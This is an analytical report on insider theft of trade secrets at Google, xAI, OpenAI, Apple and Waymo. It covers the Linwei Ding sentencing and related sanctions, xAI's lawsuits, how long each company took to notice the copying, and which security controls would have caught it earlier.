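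Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses, and the lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors couldn't show Ding had meant to cause a financial loss. On that basis, the recommended range was zero to six months, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

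Prosecutors relied on the loss they said Ding had intended. The defence cited Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding never built a product from the documents and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. The sentence was about twice the top of the range the defence proposed, so Chhabria either calculated a higher range or accepted the defence's range and went above it.

He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000, so one figure presumably has a missing or extra zero.

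Sentences in other trade-secret cases vary widely. The table compares Ding's sentence with those in the two self-driving car cases (the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* and The Star's *Ex-Apple engineer sentenced to four months for trade secrets theft* (2024)) and in two cases from other industries.

| Defendant | Subject of the secrets | Basis of conviction | Prison sentence |
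|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | AI chips and data centres | Trial, seven theft counts | 12 months less a day |
| Anthony Levandowski | Self-driving cars | Guilty plea, one theft count | 18 months, pardoned before serving it |
| Xiaolang Zhang | Self-driving cars | Guilty plea, one theft count | 120 days |
| Chenguang Gong | Missile detection and aircraft defence | Guilty plea, one theft count | 46 months |
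| Xiaorong You | Chemical coatings | Trial, including economic espionage | 168 months |

The amount of material taken doesn't explain the differences in sentencing. Levandowski pleaded guilty over a single document, yet he received a longer sentence than Ding, whom a jury convicted over 105. Gong transferred more than 3,600 files, according to the Justice Department, but their military use probably mattered more than their number. You's case shows how severely an espionage conviction can be punished, although she was also convicted of wire fraud and conspiracy.

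Ding is appealing, MLex reported in October. At trial, his lawyers argued that the documents didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that prosecutors and Google were treating violations of the company's employee rules as crimes. If an appeals court accepted the first argument, other developers would find it harder to protect documents that many of their staff can open.

### Sanctions on five Chinese entities

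On 19 October 2026 the US government sanctioned five entities linked to Ding: his company Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; the firm that manages the start-up programme MiraclePlus; two of MiraclePlus's funds; and a partnership that one of the funds owns. Neither Ding nor Rongshu, the start-up that offered him a job in 2022, is among the five.

The legal basis for the sanctions is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023. According to VOA, the law requires sanctions on foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. It doesn't require the theft to benefit a foreign government, so the espionage acquittal didn't prevent sanctions.

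Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions are "non-blocking", so they don't freeze the entities' assets. The effect of the sanctions depends on how much American money the entities had or wanted.

The case against MiraclePlus looks weaker than the case against Ding's own company. The government accuses the sanctioned entities of taking part in the theft or supporting it, which the State Department doesn't have to prove to a jury. But at trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone.

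The sanctions might also make future cases harder to notice if start-up programmes respond by publishing less about their founders. Google found the uploads after an outsider reported Ding's presentation at a MiraclePlus conference.

### xAI's suit against Li

According to Li's court filings, FBI agents searched him, his home, his car and his hotel room on 27 August 2025, the day before xAI sued him. They seized three phones, several computers, notebooks, a flash drive and other items, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation.

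Five days after xAI sued, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order. It required Li to hand over devices and accounts and to identify every place where xAI's information might be. It also barred him from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted.

Beck Reed Riden treats the order as a finding that xAI was likely to win its trade-secret claim against Li. If so, the finding was provisional. Lin made it within days, before any trial, and after Li's lawyer had conceded that some order would follow.

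The criminal investigation soon made it harder for xAI to get evidence from Li. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and Li's lawyers argued that naming his devices and accounts would give prosecutors a "link in the chain". On 9 September Lin ruled that Li had to testify under oath and respond to xAI's requests, but could refuse to answer individual questions. She also let xAI seek evidence from third parties immediately.

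xAI most needs to know where every copy went, but that is the question Li has the best reason not to answer. A civil court may draw conclusions from his silence, which could help xAI win damages but wouldn't show where the copies are. Records from the companies that run the cloud accounts are more promising, if xAI knows which accounts to ask about.

The suit against Li is separate from the one against OpenAI, so the dismissal of the OpenAI suit didn't end it.

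### Why the suit against OpenAI failed

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It alleged a "hiring spree" designed to gain access to its secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit a week later. xAI then amended its complaint, so OpenAI had to start again with a new motion. Lin granted that motion on 24 February 2026 but gave xAI until 17 March to fix the problems. On 15 June she dismissed the case for good, calling any further attempt "futile".

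In both rulings, Lin tested only xAI's allegations and did not weigh evidence about what OpenAI did. xAI never reached the stage where it had to prove its case, although a photo caption in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) says that it failed to "prove" it.

In February, Lin found that xAI had described what its employees did before joining OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. xAI pointed out that several people had left at about the same time, talked to the same recruiter on Signal, and downloaded files while negotiating job offers. These facts are consistent with OpenAI encouraging theft, but also with OpenAI hiring quickly and two new recruits deciding on their own to take code.

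xAI could not fill the gap by arguing that engineers in similar jobs were bound to use what they knew. Courts in many places accept such an argument, known as inevitable disclosure. California's courts reject it because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor, which the state doesn't allow. They have also held that merely possessing a trade secret, without using it, is not misappropriation.

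xAI also argued that OpenAI was responsible for its employees' actions. Here its early success against Li worked against it. The restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Since he never worked there, Lin saw no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took. xAI probably still made the right choice in seeking the order, because keeping the code away from a competitor is worth more than a stronger lawsuit over its use.

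Beck Reed Riden's accounts of the amended complaint don't quite match. In October 2025 the firm wrote that xAI now alleged that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training systems. In February it wrote that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or incorporated any of the secrets. The likely explanation is that xAI asserted the use without alleging facts to support it, and courts disregard bare assertions.

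Lin found that xAI still hadn't plausibly alleged in its final complaint that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI can't file the same claims again, and only an appeal could revive them.

OpenAI had also invoked a DTSA provision under which a company that sues in bad faith may have to pay the other side's legal fees. Such awards are rare. In 2019 the appeals court that covers California reversed one, holding that even a meritless claim doesn't justify fees without evidence of an improper motive. xAI is therefore unlikely to have to pay OpenAI's fees just because it lost twice.

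### Proving that copied code shaped another company's model

If xAI's suit had survived, xAI would eventually have had to prove that OpenAI used its code. In older industries, outsiders can often see signs of use, such as a competitor suddenly calling the plaintiff's customers or selling a product it previously did not know how to make. In a case brought by the design-software company Autodesk, the rival's program had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's, which was hard to explain except by copying.

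A language model offers fewer signs of theft. Training code produces the model's weights but isn't part of them, so a customer who queries the finished model can't see the code. A better test score might come from stolen methods, new data, more computing power or the company's own research. Stolen weights would be easier to recognise, because an expert could compare them with the rival's weights, provided the rival released its model or a court ordered access.

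Sarah Tishler, who wrote the Beck Reed Riden posts, argues that the difficulty is greater because even developers don't fully understand how their models work. She cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said so in 2025. This is true but only partly relevant. To show that OpenAI ran xAI's code, xAI would need OpenAI's code archives, internal messages and training records, which people can read without understanding the model. Understanding the model would matter more later, when xAI tried to show how much the code had improved OpenAI's product and how much money xAI was owed.

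The main obstacle is getting those records. A plaintiff usually gets them through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. To reach discovery, it generally has to survive a motion to dismiss, and for that it needs facts suggesting that the defendant used the trade secrets. Courts have so far declined to relax this requirement for AI companies.

In *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, the court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until trial, even though WeRide couldn't compare its code with the other company's. WeRide had accused its former chief executive and another former manager of taking its code to a new company, AllRide. AllRide showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after the former manager's last day, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also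 mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. WeRide's code would have been useful only with the radar in that position.

The argument from speed would be weaker against OpenAI. AllRide was a new company with no earlier work to build on, whereas OpenAI had been training large models since before xAI existed. AI developers often release new capabilities, and tools that write code have made it more plausible than it was in 2019 that a company could do the work independently in ten weeks. The radar argument may apply better. A plaintiff would need to find an unusual design choice that appears in both its own system and the rival's and makes little sense without the stolen code. Patent applications can sometimes reveal such choices.

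### What the remedies can recover, prevent or deter

An order to return or delete files works only on the copies the court knows about. It is enforced mainly through the penalty for disobeying it, which a court can impose only after someone discovers the violation. xAI says that Li left several accounts off the list he gave it, and an order alone can't reveal such omissions. The FBI's search warrants were more effective in Ding's case because they gave investigators the contents of his accounts whether or not he cooperated. Investigators still couldn't tell from the contents whether anyone had read or copied the files earlier.

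Court-ordered payments are poor compensation for lost secrecy. Ding's restitution is tiny compared with the cost of designing an AI chip, and Levandowski's was also small, at about $756,000. A civil award could be much larger, but an engineer is unlikely to be able to pay the value of a leading developer's code, so companies have a reason to sue the new employer as well.

Whether a court can prevent harm depends on how quickly it acts. The order that kept Li from joining OpenAI came 39 days after the alleged copying, before he could start work there, so it may have prevented some harm. Ding was sentenced more than four years after his first upload. An injunction against a rival's product could also limit the damage, but the plaintiff would first have to produce evidence that the rival used the trade secrets.

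It is hard to say how much any of this deters theft. Ding will spend 364 days in prison if he serves the full term, fewer than the 587 days Google took to discover his uploads. The arrest, the trial and the loss of a career may matter more to a well-paid engineer than the length of the sentence, but none of these punishments follows if the company never notices the theft.

The dismissal of xAI's suit suggests that companies hiring from competitors run little legal risk if they neither ask for secrets nor use them. But Uber's $245 million settlement with Waymo shows how expensive a dispute can become when the former employer has outside evidence that the new employer may be using its designs. Employers therefore have good reason to keep recruits' files from previous jobs off their systems, as OpenAI says it did by withdrawing Li's offer.

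## Why did the companies not notice sooner?

In most of the known cases, the company's systems recorded the copying, but nobody checked the records for days, months or, in Linwei Ding's case at Google, more than a year and a half. The main exception is the OpenAI case, where much of the alleged taking would have left the company no record.

### Nine cases side by side

In the table, "proved" marks what a jury's verdict established, and "admitted" marks what someone who pleaded guilty has admitted. Everything else is alleged, including the dates of first notice, which are mostly based on the companies' own accounts.

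| Case | Asset | Channel | First known taking | First notice | Detection lag | What prompted the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding (Google) | AI chip and data-centre documents (proved) | Uploads to a personal cloud account (proved) | 21 May 2022 | About 29 December 2023 | 587 days | A tip from outside |
| Xuechen Li (xAI) | Grok source code | Upload to personal storage | 25 July 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 17 days | A review of security logs |
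| Jimmy Fraiture (xAI) | Source code | AirDrop to a personal device | 31 July 2025 | 11 August to 24 September 2025 | 11 to 55 days | Probably the inquiry into Li |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan (OpenAI) | Private meetings, confidential documents | Hidden recorder, photographs, Dropbox | About 28 September 2026 for the recorder, perhaps much earlier for the rest | About 30 September 2026 for the recorder | 2 days for the recorder, perhaps over a year for the rest | Staff found the recorder |
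| Samaneh Ghandali (Google) | Hundreds of files, some on phone processors | A third-party communications platform | By August 2023 | By August 2023 | Unknown | Google's security systems |
| Chang Liu (Apple) | Dozens of hardware files | Network storage that stayed open after he left | About 9 February 2026 | By 10 July 2026 | At most 151 days | Messages on a colleague's work laptop |
| "Employee X" (OpenAI) | More than 100 files on an unreleased device | Personal accounts | By 2 June 2026 | 10 July to 9 October 2026 | 38 to 129 days | Apple's lawsuit |
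| Anthony Levandowski (Waymo) | About 14,000 design files; one tracking document (admitted) | Work laptop, then a removable drive | December 2015 | December 2016 | About a year | A supplier's misdirected email, at least in part |
| Xiaolang Zhang (Apple) | Car-project files and hardware (admitted) | His wife's laptop, and by hand (admitted) | Late April 2018 | 30 April 2018 | Under a week | A manager's suspicion |

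Several of these entries are less certain than they look. The Justice Department says the trial evidence covered uploads from about May 2022, but the theft counts begin on 1 June, so the verdict didn't establish the date of 21 May. xAI says Li admitted the copying, but only its account of the admission is public. OpenAI found the recorder "on or around" 30 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), and the company inferred the installation date, so the two-day lag is approximate.

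Two of the cases happened at Google. One had the longest lag, and the other is the only case where security software seems to have raised the alarm by itself. The size of a company's security budget therefore explains little about how quickly it notices.

### Four ways to miss a theft

A company can't detect activity that its systems don't record. If Alfozan taped meetings and photographed documents with his own devices, OpenAI had no log of either. Google likewise had no log of the photographs of screens that Ghandali and her husband allegedly took after it had caught her file transfers. Fraiture's alleged AirDrop transfer may also have gone unrecorded, if xAI's software monitored only the network.

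Far more often, a record existed but nobody examined it. Ding's uploads are the clearest example because Google found them in its own network history as soon as it had a reason to look. The search can't have taken more than about a week, since Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024.

Ding's laptop held other unread evidence. While applying to the start-up programme MiraclePlus in 2023, he downloaded software that changes a speaker's voice in real time, The Wire China reported. Prosecutors said he had listed a Google vice-president as a reference and set up an email account in that person's name, and that MiraclePlus had arranged a call. The laptop's logs show that he later deleted the software. Many people install such software for games, so the download would have meant little without the uploads.

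xAI took 17 days to act on its record of Li's alleged upload. Waymo, Apple and OpenAI also had old records of what Levandowski, Liu and Employee X allegedly took, but they examined them only after an email, a set of messages or a lawsuit sent them looking.

After interviewing Ding on 8 December 2023, Google seems to have failed in a different way, by closing the case too early. It had noticed the 66 newer files within days, but its investigator, Bradley Fuller, relied on Ding's signed statement.

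Fuller's decision was a mistake, though it had some justification. The 66 files had gone to a different personal account from the earlier uploads, so a search limited to that account would have found nothing more. But a search of everything Ding had sent found the earlier uploads three weeks later, and Google could have run that search on 8 December. The decision accounts for only the last 21 of the 587 days. Before that, the uploads went unnoticed because nobody had examined the logs.

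Google may have made the same mistake with Ghandali, whose signed statement prosecutors also call false. It isn't publicly known whether Google kept investigating after she signed it.

In other cases, different parts of a company may each have had a fact that looked harmless on its own. During the interview, Fuller thought Ding was not in the office, while Google's door records showed that his badge was used to enter the building that day. Google also told employees to report remote work from abroad, according to the Department of Justice. But the comparison failed even though badge times and network addresses were already in one database.

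The same explanation is plausible in other cases. Whoever handled Li's resignation at xAI on 28 July knew he was leaving, and by then the security software had allegedly recorded his upload. At Apple, people were asking Liu to return his equipment while a server recorded activity in storage that should have been closed to him. OpenAI had Alfozan's questions about meeting rooms and footage of him near one of them. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, because court papers describe what a company knew and seldom which team knew it. In Zhang's case, by contrast, his manager took a suspicion about his resignation to Apple's security team, which could check it against the network records.

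### How ordinary work hides copying

Ding and Li were both allowed to open most of what they took. The suspicious step was sending it out, which is hard to spot at a large company. Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads in a day. Spending ten seconds checking each one would take about 2,100 people a full eight-hour day.

Collecting the material looked even more ordinary. Ding had been pasting work documents into his notes since he joined Google in 2019, long before he ran a Chinese start-up, so software that looks for changes in behaviour might not have found any at that stage. The Wire China reported that the PDFs he eventually uploaded included 4,374 screenshots. A program that searches for words can't find them in a screenshot unless it first converts the image into text.

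Ding's lawyers told the jury that the notes were personal and meant to help him remember his work. Ding had said in an FBI interview that he took them "only for my career", but the judge kept the interview out of the trial because the agents hadn't read him his rights. The jury rejected the defence, but many engineers do keep notes for the reason his lawyers gave, and a log of their note-taking would look much like a log of his.

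Employees also use the same cloud services at work and at home. Ding uploaded files from Google's network to Google's own cloud. Li allegedly used iCloud, where people back up photographs, and GitHub, where programmers store code. Blocking or flagging every connection to these services would interrupt much normal work, so the software has to distinguish personal accounts from company ones. Companies can make that distinction harder themselves. OpenAI alleges that both Apple and xAI did so, which Apple denies.

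Fast hiring probably matters less than the factors above. It may help explain why xAI, which entered the market only in November 2023, gave Li such broad access and trusted his exit certificate. But Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first known upload, and Liu had been at Apple for eight years when he left.

### When insiders take things

Much of the advice to watch departing employees rests on research from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) reported in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* that in more than half of 48 cases, the insider took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving.

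For a closer analysis, they began with 93 cases of stolen intellectual property and kept the 26 that had exact dates and in which the theft came before the person's departure and the discovery after it. For each case, they counted the days between the last known theft and the departure. They then fitted a curve to the 26 results and drew 1,000 simulated data sets from it. About 70% of last thefts fell within the final 60 days of employment, and slightly more than 30% within the final three weeks.

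The curve is a geometric distribution, which also describes how many times you have to roll a die to get a six. Counting back from the departure, each day has about a 2% chance of being the day of the last theft, provided that no later day was. The share of last thefts in the final *d* days is then:

1 − (1 − 0.02049)^*d*

This gives 71% for 60 days and 93% for 130 days, roughly where Moore and colleagues saw a steep fall in the value of looking back further. However, the curve fitted poorly, and the real cases differed from it in a statistical test (p = 0.017). Moore and colleagues used it anyway because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried and they had so few cases.

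The cases are also all more than 13 years old. CERT collected them over roughly the decade before the paper, which came out only the year after Google Drive launched. All the cases ended up in US courts, and Moore and colleagues warn that the pattern may differ in countries with longer notice periods.

Several of the newer cases fit the pattern of employees taking files shortly before they leave. Li's alleged upload came seven days before his last day at xAI, and Employee X allegedly sent files on his last day at OpenAI. Levandowski resigned about six weeks after his download. Ding's main series of uploads does not fit, because it ended 248 days before the date he gave as his last at Google.

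But Ding also uploaded the 66 files on 2 December, 34 days before that date. If those files counted as stolen intellectual property, CERT's method would place him among the last-minute thieves. The method uses the date of the last theft, whereas detection lag starts with the first. It would therefore group someone who copied files for a year, including on their final day, with someone who copied files only on that day.

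CERT's study included only cases that came to light after the person had left. This excluded people like Alfozan, whose employer caught him while he still worked there, and cases like Liu's, in which the alleged taking began after he left. The study can't show how many insiders take material and stay.

The AI cases also fit the finding by Moore and colleagues that all the thefts they studied had left technical traces the employer could have reviewed. They assumed that a company can log everything cheaply but can't have people closely examine everyone's logs all the time, and Google described a similar position at trial. However, the study required an exact date for each theft, and a theft that left no trace would probably not have had one.

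### What the known cases leave out

Nobody knows how many thefts companies have missed, and the missing cases distort the detection lags as well as the count. If an engineer began copying files on 1 January 2026 and went unnoticed for as long as Ding did, the company would not find out until August 2027. A theft that began in 2025 or 2026 can be in the table only if it was detected fairly quickly, so the shorter lags at xAI and OpenAI are not evidence that companies have become better at detection since Ding's time.

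Logs were probably also less common across all thefts than in the known cases, because a company may never learn of a theft that left no trace.

The public learns about a known theft largely from what the company chooses to disclose, and a company that sues has reasons to appear careful. xAI told the court it used NIST 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information, as its security baseline. It also said it complied with SOC 2, a common auditing framework, and had a dedicated information security team. It didn't say how often that team read the logs, though readers could learn more about the 17 days from that than from either standard.

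Criminal charges also tend to emphasize a company's safeguards over their failures, because prosecutors too have to show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The Ding indictments list Google's controls at length but don't explain why the location alert failed.

Trial testimony is better evidence because witnesses give it under oath and the other side can question them. Of the nine cases, only Ding's has reached a trial verdict. The public learned about the stripped context, the six million daily events and the case that Fuller closed through that trial. Google may therefore look worse than companies whose security staff have never testified before a jury.

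## Which controls would have caught the copying earlier?

An alert on bulk uploads to personal accounts could have flagged Linwei Ding's copying at Google on 21 May 2022 and Xuechen Li's alleged copying at xAI on 25 July 2025, the first known day in each case. A review prompted by Ding's resignation would have caught his copying at most three days earlier than Google did, and only if it had covered much more than the previous three months. Software that inspects files would not have found the recorder at OpenAI.

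These results are inferred from what each control does and the dates in court papers and testimony, on the assumption that someone reads each alarm within a day. That assumption is generous, since Google took 587 days to act on its logs of the uploads and xAI took 17. Ding's uploads were proved at trial, and Anthony Levandowski and Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty to part of the taking they were accused of, but all the other copying is only alleged.

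### Alerts and blocks on uploads to personal accounts

Web traffic from a work laptop usually passes through a company gateway, or through a program on the laptop, that can record where files go. The company can log uploads to personal storage, raise an alarm when they pass a threshold, or block them. Blocking is awkward when employees use the same service for work, but some services, including Google Drive, let the gateway mark each request so that only company accounts can sign in.

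Google already logged transfers to Google Drive, so the main missing control was an alert based on the number of files. An alert set at 100 files per person per day would have gone off on 21 May 2022, when Ding uploaded 129. By then, he had not yet copied about 90% of the 1,255 documents that the government says he took. Blocking these transfers outright would have stopped the first 129 uploads too.

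After that day Ding's uploads averaged just over three documents a day, so a daily threshold might have missed many of them. A running 90-day total for each person would have been safer. By the end of July 2022 he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, so any threshold below that would have raised an alarm that summer.

Counting files would have worked less well in Li's case, because xAI says he compressed them first, and compression can turn thousands of files into one. An alarm on any transfer of company material to personal storage would still have gone off on 25 July, a week before he left xAI. For the former OpenAI employee known as Employee X, who allegedly sent more than a hundred files to personal accounts, the same alarm could have gone off by 2 June 2026, 38 to 129 days before OpenAI found out.

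Someone also has to read the alarms. The federal standard NIST 800-171, whose third revision xAI says it used as its baseline, requires organisations to review their logs but lets them decide how often. A company could therefore follow the standard and still take 17 days to review its logs.

Upload alerts can't detect transfers by other channels, so they would have missed Jimmy Fraiture's alleged AirDrop transfer at xAI and the removable drive Levandowski used. Blocking one channel may also push people towards another. After Google caught Samaneh Ghandali's file transfers in 2023, she and her husband allegedly photographed screens instead.

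### What data loss prevention software compares

Data loss prevention (DLP) software can recognise a protected document in several ways, and Ding's copying defeated only some of them. Google's tool relied on context, such as the author or source folder, which was lost when Ding pasted the text into his notes.

Another method is exact fingerprinting, in which the software calculates a short code from every byte of a file. Identical files have the same code whatever their names, but changing one letter produces a completely different code. This method would have caught an employee who uploaded a Google design document unaltered, but it would have missed Ding's PDFs because each was a new file made from pasted notes.

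Content matching works on smaller pieces. The software splits each protected document into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and stores a fingerprint for each run. A 500-word page has 493 such runs:

500 − 8 + 1 = 493

Monitoring software can store every run of eight consecutive words from a confidential page. If someone pastes 200 consecutive words from that page into a note, the note contains 193 of the stored runs. An alert set at 50 matches would catch the copying even though the author, folder and file format have all changed. Two people who write independently about the same chip will rarely share 50 of these runs unless both copied a standard notice.

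| What the software compares | Ding's pasted notes | Li's allegedly renamed and compressed files |
|---|---|---|
| Author, source folder and other context | Missed, according to trial testimony | Unclear |
| File name | Probably an alarm | Probably missed |
| Exact fingerprint of the file | Missed | An alarm if the software can open the archive |
| Runs of words or code | Probably an alarm, except for screenshots | An alarm if the software can open the archive |
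| The same, with text read from images | Probably an alarm | An alarm if the software can open the archive |

File names are the crudest of these signals, but they might have been enough at Google. The Wire China reported that many of Ding's PDFs had names matching Google's internal codenames for its advanced chips. Checking outgoing file names against a list of those codenames would probably have raised an alarm in 2022, though it isn't publicly known whether the first 129 files had such names. Renaming files, which xAI says Li did, defeats this method.

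Screenshots are the main weakness of content matching in Ding's case, and his PDFs contained 4,374 of them. Even if each one filled a page, more than 9,000 of the roughly 14,000 pages would have held something else, presumably mostly text, so software that compared only text could still have caught much of the material.

Content matching also requires someone to choose which documents to protect. Only 55 of the nearly 600 documents from the first summer were alleged trade secrets. The theft charges begin on 1 June 2022, so if Google had fingerprinted only its most valuable documents, the first match might have come in June instead of on 21 May. The choice would also have been hard to make from the labels. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Google's staff "weren't labeling things correctly", according to Bloomberg Government. That was a defence argument, but software that protects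 only labelled documents would miss any that staff had failed to label.

### Monitoring the laptop itself

Device monitoring records what happens on the laptop as well as what crosses the network. A program on the laptop can log that someone exported 129 notes as PDFs, copied a folder to a removable drive or sent files to a nearby phone. It then sends the record to a server, where the employee can't delete it.

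An alert on bulk PDF exports could have flagged Ding's copying slightly before any material left Google. He had to convert his notes to PDFs before uploading them, and Google's logs from his laptop recorded such activity in detail. They later showed him deleting thousands of exported PDFs and emptying the trash folder. Pasting material into the notes probably wasn't unusual enough to question, but exporting more than a hundred notes in a day is, even for someone who takes a lot of notes.

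In Li's case, the best signal may have been the concealment that xAI alleges, such as deleting logs and renaming files. Engineers do each of these things for ordinary reasons, so an alert triggered by any one of them would produce many false alarms. An alert that required several of them plus a transfer to personal storage, all from one laptop within a day, would produce fewer, and it could have been triggered on 25 July.

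Device monitoring is also the only control discussed here that would probably have caught Fraiture and Levandowski on the day they copied the files. AirDrop transfers start on the laptop, so software on it can record them even when they bypass the company's network. Waymo's lawyers told a court in 2017 that Levandowski had downloaded the files on 11 December 2015 and, three days later, kept a card reader plugged into his work computer for eight hours. An alarm on either date would have come about a year before the supplier's misdirected email.

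Laptop monitoring does not detect a phone pointed at the screen. Monitoring also doesn't help when the person uses their own equipment, as prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan did with his recorders at OpenAI.

### How far back should a resignation review go?

When someone resigns, a company can search its records for what that person copied and sent out. Ding gave notice on 26 December 2023. A search of the previous 30 days would have gone back to 26 November, and a search of the previous 90 days to 27 September. Either would have found the 66 files he uploaded on 2 December, which Google already knew about, but would have missed his main uploads, which had ended on 2 May, 238 days before he resigned. The search would have had to go back 584 days to include the first upload.

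| Check | Earliest alarm (inferred) | What it would have found | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on the first bulk upload | 21 May 2022 | The first 129 files | 587 |
| Yearly review of each engineer's uploads | By 21 May 2023 | Everything uploaded by the review date | At least 222 |
| Full search during the December inquiry | 8 December 2023 | The whole series | 21 |
| 30-day look-back at resignation | 26 December 2023 | The 66 files | None |
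| 90-day look-back at resignation | 26 December 2023 | The 66 files | None |
| Look-back over his whole employment | 26 December 2023 | The whole series | 3 |

Even a thorough resignation review would have come too late to protect the documents. All of them had been in Ding's personal account for months, and according to the Justice Department he had also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Three more days of warning would mainly have helped the FBI, which searched his house the day before his flight to Beijing.

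A full search on 8 December looks much more useful than a 21-day head start suggests, because it would have found the uploads before Ding made that download. Google could not have removed the files from his personal account by itself, but it could have called the FBI while he had copies in fewer places.

The yearly review doesn't depend on a resignation, so it also covers people who copy files and stay. The worst timing for catching Ding would have been a review early on 21 May 2022, just before his first upload, and another a year later. The second would have come after he had finished that series of uploads, but 222 days before Google learned of it.

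A curve that CERT researchers fitted to 26 older cases gives some evidence about how long the review window should be. It places about 46% of insiders' last thefts within 30 days before departure and about 84% within 90 days. Ding's main uploads ended 248 days before his intended last day. The curve places only about one in 170 last thefts that far back, but it fitted the data poorly, so it is least reliable at that extreme. The study measured only when insiders took material, not whether a review would have caught them.

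CERT's researchers saw little benefit in looking back beyond about 130 days. A 130-day window counted back from 26 December starts on 18 August 2023, one day before Ding uploaded his product video for the start-up programme MiraclePlus from his work laptop. A reviewer who followed up on the record of that upload could have found his outside business without a tip. If the window is counted back from his planned last day, as CERT counted, it starts nine days after the upload.

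A company could search a short window of records for everyone who resigns, and extend the search to all of a person's records whenever the short one finds something. Google had an obvious reason to extend the search in Ding's case, because he resigned 18 days after telling its investigator on 8 December that he wasn't leaving. A full search is also a small job for one person. Google's search in late December found uploads 19 months old, so the company had kept the records and could filter them by employee.

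The length of the look-back matters less in the other cases. Any look-back on 28 July 2025 would have covered Li's alleged upload three days earlier, and xAI would have found it two weeks sooner. Levandowski resigned about six weeks after his download, so a 90-day look-back would have covered it but a 30-day one would not. Employee X allegedly sent files on his last day, so OpenAI would have had to search again after he left. Apple ran this kind of review on Zhang and found the copying within days.

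### Limiting access, and ending it

Least privilege limits what each person can open. For design documents, this means a list of approved readers for each project, with an owner who removes people when their work changes. For code, a company can divide its repository so that engineers see only the components they work on. Both reduce how much an insider can collect, but neither raises an alarm unless the person tries to open something they don't have access to.

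How much this would have limited Ding depends on what his job required. The Department of Justice says he worked on GPU software, but three of the seven categories of stolen secrets concerned Google's own TPUs. If he didn't need the TPU documents, stricter access lists could have kept those three categories from him. But The Wire China reports that he worked on both kinds of chip, in which case the lists might have stopped very little.

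Shorter access lists would also have made the logs more useful. If the list for a TPU specification had held 300 names instead of 160,000, an attempt by someone not on it would have been worth asking about. The only denied attempts known from the case came on 28 December 2023, when Ding tried to open pages that were closed to him, and Google didn't act on them. It is impossible to infer how much earlier stricter lists would have exposed the copying, because nobody knows which documents they would have closed to him.

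Least privilege would have been harder to apply to Li, who helped train Grok, because someone who trains a model may have to run code from most of the system. xAI could perhaps have blocked his access to some material, such as product plans or data-centre software. That might have prevented the loss of what xAI later called its "entire code base", but it wouldn't have alerted the company to the copying.

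Cutting access when someone gives notice would have come too late in the two best-known cases. Li allegedly copied the files three days before he resigned. Ding finished his main uploads almost eight months before his resignation, so the control would have prevented only his attempts of 28 December. It might have stopped Employee X, whose alleged transfers fell in his last days, and possibly Fraiture, but the dates on which either gave notice aren't public.

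A check on former employees' access would have helped most clearly at Apple, where Chang Liu allegedly downloaded dozens of files after he had left. Apple intended to close his access and blames a bug for the failure. NIST 800-171 requires organisations to disable access when a job ends, within a period they set themselves. Apple's experience suggests that someone should also try the old account a day later to check that it no longer works. For Liu, that check would have taken place on 23 January 2026, more than two weeks before the first alleged download.

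### Combining badge, login and travel records

Google's "Impossible Location Signal" was designed to compare where an employee's account connected with where their badge opened a door. The first known occasion when it could have flagged Ding was 4 December 2023, when another employee scanned his badge while he was in China. That was 25 days before the tip and four days before Google's investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed him. Fuller already thought that Ding wasn't in the office. If an alarm had given him proof before the interview that someone was faking Ding's presence, Ding's explanation of the 66 files would have been much harder to believe.

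Comparing logins with approved travel might have raised an alarm up to 426 days before the tip. Ding spent 147 days in China from 29 October 2022. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad, but the public record doesn't show whether he reported it or connected to Google's network during the trip. If he connected without permission, the alarm could have come as early as about 29 October. It would have revealed only an unreported trip, and someone would still have had to look at his uploads to find the copying.

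Flight bookings would have been good evidence in two cases, but an employer can't normally see private ones. Google didn't know that Ding had booked a one-way ticket on 14 December. Alfozan, his wife and a third family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia via Istanbul, according to Gioino. Both bookings became useful only once the FBI was involved.

Employment records are easier for a company to use. A daily check of active accounts against a list of former employees would probably have flagged Liu's account on about 9 February 2026, when he allegedly used Apple's network storage. A check of building entries against a list of people on leave could have flagged Zhang on 28 April 2018, when he visited Apple's campus during his paternity leave. This second signal is much weaker, because new parents sometimes visit the office.

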